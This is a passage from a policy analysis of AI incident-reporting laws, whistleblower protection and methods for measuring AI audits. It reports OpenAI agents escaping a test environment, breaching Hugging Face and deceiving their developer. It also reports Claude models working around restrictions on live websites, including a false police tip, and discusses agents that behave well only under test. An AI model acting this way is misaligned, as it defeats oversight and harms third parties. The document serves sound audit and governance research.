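The injury conditions exclude many incidents. For example, if a thief copied the coding agent's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury conditions for stolen weights and loss of control.

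| Law or proposal | Status | Usual deadline | Covers loss of control without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | Generally not |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Generally not |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only if it causes a listed harm |
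| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours | Yes |
| ASSURE Act | Bill in California | 24 hours | Yes, for incidents like those of summer 2026 |

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The ASSURE Act would shorten the deadline to one hour.

Large developers in Illinois must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers even models that customers never see. However, developers assess the risks themselves, and the state keeps the summaries confidential.

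### Protection for whistleblowers

External audits uncover far less fraud than tips do, so whistleblower rules may matter as much as audits. An engineer at the coding agent's developer might know that staff deleted the worst test results, while an outsider who read only the remaining files would see nothing wrong.

Illinois prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the state, federal authorities or certain managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with its directors and officers every quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company doesn't have to show it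 to that person.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It would not cover an engineer who builds the agent's payment tools, although the state's general whistleblower law offers separate protection.

California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and the ASSURE Act would strengthen that protection. New York's RAISE Act has no such provisions. The FRONTIER Act has none either, though the earlier federal draft had a heading for them.

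### Two incidents from 2026

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The attack caused no known death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for requiring a report was that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each part of that condition, including whether the test had been designed to provoke such behaviour.

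The Illinois definition would leave the same doubt. An Illinois auditor might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI managed its internal agents, but possibly months later and in a report that OpenAI could redact. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether this would cover a model a company was only testing.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on loss of control fits this case best, because it would have required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it, even though nobody was hurt. Bauer-Kahan's office designed the ASSURE Act to require reports of such incidents too, within 24 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have received the report in confidence, and the public might have seen only an anonymous entry in an annual summary, which is less than it learned from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

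The second case is closer to the coding agent. In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described unintended actions Claude models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

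In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

None of the American laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report the tip. It injured nobody and didn't threaten a catastrophe. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so its training may not have used enough computing power to count as a frontier model under the law. The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could reasonably deny that one false tip qualifies.

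A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much either. Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that notices after two months and reports the next day has complied. To notice in less than two months, Anthropic would have needed to check what its models were doing on real websites soon after each evaluation.

A law could directly require, for example, that a developer review the logs within a week after giving a model live internet access, and an auditor could check the dates. The Illinois audit comes fairly close to this, because it assesses internal controls and the framework has to explain how the company identifies critical incidents. But a company could pass with a system that looks only for catastrophes. California's embedded evaluators might have noticed the tip sooner, but only if they had been reading the logs of routine tests on a small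 model.

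## How to measure whether an instrument works

A legislator choosing between yearly audits and evaluators who work inside the company would want to know how often each finds a serious fault. Nobody appears to have published that figure for either, but researchers have measured it for other kinds of auditor. In one experiment on factories in India, they also measured whether the companies behaved better as a result.

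### Seven measures

| Measure | What it tells people who rely on the instrument |
|---|---|
| Validity | Whether it measures what its name suggests |
| Detection rate | The share of real faults that it finds |
| False-alarm rate | The share of sound products in which it reports a fault |
| Agreement | How often two auditors reach the same result |
| Resistance to gaming | Whether a developer can get a better result without improving the product |
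| Effect on conduct | Whether the developer behaves better because of it |
| Cost | The money and staff time it takes, and the secrets it exposes |

The other figures mean little if an instrument isn't valid. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study showing that AI hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. A tool could favour white applicants for engineering jobs and Black applicants for sales jobs, so that the two biases cancel out in the overall figures. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

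Agreement between auditors is easy to overstate because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two auditors read the same 100 runs of the coding agent and each flags ten as violations. If they have only three flagged runs in common, they still agree on 86 of the 100, but two people who each picked ten runs at random would agree on about 82. Low agreement between AI auditors would not be surprising, since Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7 percent used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

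An auditor can measure how well a test resists gaming by keeping some of the test situations secret. Suppose an AI agent bypasses 30 of 1,000 restrictions, then bypasses only 2 after the developer sees the test and retrains it. If the agent still bypasses 30 of 1,000 in the secret situations, the retraining improved its score on the test the developer saw but not its behavior in the secret situations.

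Most published criteria concern how an assessment is set up. Bogen compares assessments by their scope and by the assessor's independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to keep editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and disclose their methods. It also calls on companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would produce some data on agreement between evaluators.

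CDT has described eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The first two dangers are failures of validity. The third would probably show up as a weak effect on conduct, which CDT has criticized in New York City's law on hiring tools.

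An assessor can be independent and open about its methods and still miss most faults. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding test, in which an approach is effective to the extent that people can show that using it causes the desired effects, such as diagnosing problems with a system.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 10 percent of the coding agent's versions have a serious fault. An audit finds 60 percent of these faults, and wrongly reports a fault in 5 percent of sound versions. Out of 1,000 versions, 100 are faulty. The auditor catches 60 of them and passes 40. Of the 900 sound versions, the auditor passes 855 and wrongly faults 45. The chance that a version with a clean report is faulty is therefore

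40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5 percent

and the chance that a version with an adverse report is faulty is

60 / (60 + 45) ≈ 57 percent.

After a clean report, the risk is a little less than half what it was before, and almost half of the adverse reports are wrong. In the next table, the detection rate varies while false alarms stay at 5 percent.

| Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an adverse report |
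|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

An audit that detects 5 percent of faults is worthless here, because it also flags 5 percent of sound versions. Better detection is most useful to customers who rely on clean reports. It is less useful to a regulator who wants to ban a version after an adverse report, because the 45 false alarms remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent while detection stays at 60 percent would raise the chance that a version with an adverse report is faulty from 57 to 87 percent.

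How much money better detection saves depends on the cost of a missed fault. If 10 in every 100 versions are faulty, raising the detection rate from 60 to 90 percent catches three more of them. If a fault that reaches customers does $50 million of damage on average, this prevents $1.5 million of expected damage per version, provided the developer repairs what the auditor finds. That could well cover the extra cost of an AAL-2 audit over AAL-1, but nobody has measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds.

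The 10 percent is a guess, and people who disagree about it can still agree on how far a report should change their estimates. With these rates, a clean report multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.42 and an adverse report multiplies them by 12, whatever the starting estimate. Someone who began at 1 percent should move to about 11 percent after an adverse report.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between types of problem. An auditor might find 95 percent of missing approvals but just 5 percent of the agents that behave well only in tests. A clean report from that auditor is good evidence about the approvals but almost no evidence about how the agent behaves outside tests.

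### Planted faults and second teams

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to hide known faults and count how many the auditor finds. Anthropic did this on a small scale in its experiments with hidden objectives. A larger exercise might use 50 versions of the coding agent with a planted fault and 100 without. An auditor who finds 30 of the 50 faults has a detection rate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 45 to 74 percent.

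The sound versions matter too, because an auditor who reported a fault in every version would find all 50 faults. Five false alarms in 100 sound versions would put the true false-alarm rate between about 2 and 11 percent. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so researchers should plant several kinds and report a rate for each.

When nobody knows how many faults there are, a second team can help estimate the total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Similarly, suppose team A finds 12 faults in the coding agent, team B separately finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. Team A has found 6 of team B's 10 faults, which suggests that it finds about 60 percent of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found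 16 between them, so about 4 remain undiscovered.

This calculation assumes that the faults team A misses are no harder than the others for team B to find. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both teams will miss the same faults and the estimate of 4 will be too low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees value in having outside assessors use a different method to check whether a safety conclusion holds up. A team that reads logs from real use would therefore be a better check on a team of testers than a second team of testers would.

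### Inspecting the auditors

In finance, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) review auditors' files from a selection of audits each year. They count an audit as seriously deficient if the auditors did not gather enough evidence to support their opinion on the accounts. The accounts may still be correct, so the deficiency rate measures the quality of auditors' work, not the share of errors they miss.

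The Big Four accounting firms' rate was 12 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It rose to 26 percent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates by firm: 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had 33 and 34 percent.

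Other auditors did worse than the Big Four. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 39 percent in 2024, down from 46 percent in 2023. Its inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the audits of brokerage firms they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement was luck at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits got better or the inspections got more lenient. Under the second Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study of the 2024 improvement but not of the larger one in 2025. The post suggests that leniency is the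 explanation but says any answer is speculative, because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft findings secret.

The Center for Audit Quality represents the audit industry. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) describes the same figures as a sign of meaningful progress and adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

In finance, the rate at which companies have to correct published accounts is a separate measure that could help settle the question, because a lenient inspector does nothing to prevent the errors behind those corrections. If corrections became more common while deficiency rates fell, that would be evidence that inspectors were being lenient.

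A body that inspected AI auditors would have far fewer audits to examine. If it looked at six in a year and found one deficient, the true rate of deficient audits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 64 percent. It would learn more by repeating individual tests from each audit.

### Later incidents

Serious incidents could serve as a measure of AI audits, as corrected accounts do for financial audits. Suppose auditors give clean reports to 200 versions of various agents, and nine of them cause a serious incident within a year. That is 4.5 percent, the same as in the worked example, where the audit found 60 percent of faults. But a useless audit would give the same result if only 4.5 percent of versions had been faulty to begin with.

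To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow some versions that had no audit or that got an adverse report. Developers will usually repair a version after an adverse report, which is good for customers but removes the comparison. Incident counts also depend on someone noticing the incidents. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for a long time, and other incidents may never be noticed.

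### The Gujarat trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which companies get a new kind of audit, so researchers can compare them fairly with the companies that don't. The best example comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases.

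The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

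The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
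4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent fell in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit.

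Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. If every violation the auditors reported was real, the study's figures imply that they disclosed about 35 percent of violations under the old system and about 86 percent under the new one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

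Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the factories that later submitted audits.

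The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Assigning auditors at random, for example, achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. False reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 percent of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

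### From 473 factories to a few developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The finding about payment is the most likely to apply to AI, because AI auditors also want the next contract. A credit-rating study that Duflo and colleagues cite supports this finding. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

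The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would oversee the accreditation of auditors and assign them to audits, and industry fees would fund the audits. Gujarat's regulator put factories into its new system without asking them, but AI developers could choose whether to join the fee scheme, so a developer with something to hide might stay out.

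A rule against payments that depend on findings is weaker than either system, because an auditor paid a fixed fee can still lose next year's work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's separate guidelines on independence because they overlook pending job offers and do not address evaluators who soften a report in the hope of future access. The factories in Gujarat could not turn away an auditor they disliked, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a legal right of access for whichever auditor the clearinghouse sends.

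Other parts of the Gujarat trial apply less well to AI audits. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to, while an honest AI auditor may not know how to find the fault. A back-check works because a second reading from the same chimney is close to the true value. But if the coding agent recognises both the test and the back-check, the second result will repeat the first mistake. Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator with a record of enforcing them.

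There are too few frontier developers for a trial of the same kind. Suppose six took part, three under each system. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even a result in which all three under the new system did better than the other three would occur by luck alone one time in 20.

Researchers could randomise smaller units instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that embedded assessors cover at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of models. Six developers would have 18 such areas between them, and researchers could pick nine at random for unannounced back-checks. But staff in different areas talk to each other, so the checks might also improve conduct in the unchecked areas, and the comparison would then understate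 their effect.

The Gujarat trial therefore gives strong reason not to let developers choose and pay their auditors, but much less reason to expect independent auditors to find a model's faults.

### Comparing a borrowed framework with a model-specific tool

Tests of assurance methods for AI have been much smaller. Kim and colleagues built a procedure from a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template. Assessors use it to examine how an organisation built a system and how well the system performs. The researchers tried it on two systems, one that labels documents at a large company and one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency. They also interviewed six experts.

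Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the procedure is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they ran the pilots themselves and had no list of known faults to compare their findings with, so the pilots can't show what share of faults the procedure detects. They also didn't test whether good procedures lead to good systems. They rely on this as a "widely accepted premise" and acknowledge that a rigorous test would need long studies in several fields. Certificates such as ISO 42001 depend on much the same premise.

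To compare a borrowed framework with a model-specific tool, researchers could try both on the same agents. Suppose they prepare 60 versions of the coding agent, each with its own release records and test logs. Half have no serious fault. The other 30 have one of three faults, ten versions for each:

- the agent uses passwords that it finds in files;
- some customers get the agent without its freezing software;
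- staff deleted the worst test results before they approved the release.

One group of teams does a process audit in the style of ISO 42001, reading documents and interviewing staff. A second group runs behavioural tests on the agent. A third splits the same budget between the two methods. Within each group, versions are assigned to teams at random, and no team knows how many versions are faulty. For each version, the team estimates the probability of a serious fault and writes down what it thinks the fault is. A second team from the same group repeats some of the work to measure agreement.

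The mix of faults matters because process auditors will probably be best at finding the deleted results, and testers at finding the passwords. If a study used only one kind of fault, its results would mostly reflect which method its designers preferred. It would be more useful to measure how many faults each method misses and whether the mixed teams find more for the same money.

To measure resistance to gaming, the researchers could explain each method to a separate group and ask that group to hide the same faults better. They would then measure how far detection falls.

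Thirty faults may be too few. If the testers found 24 and the process auditors 18, the difference could still be luck. With 100 faults, a result of 80 against 60 would be hard to explain as luck.

| Part of the design | What people have tried |
|---|---|
| Planting faults in models | Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment and *AuditBench* |
| One team alters models and another looks for the changes | AISI's exercise on deliberate underperformance |
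| Examining process and results in working AI systems | Two pilots by Kim and colleagues, without planted faults |
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | The Gujarat trial, but apparently nobody in AI |
| Planting faults in an AI developer's records | Apparently nobody |
| Using both kinds of instrument on the same faulty models | Apparently nobody |

The design doesn't measure the effect on conduct, which researchers can study only in real companies over a longer time. Planting the records would be the hardest part. Researchers can invent minutes and test logs, but they can't easily invent a staff for the auditors to interview. A real developer would have to volunteer and let a few senior people insert false records for some weeks, with safeguards so that nobody acted on them. Companies already do something similar when they send their own employees fake phishing emails to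 see who reports them.
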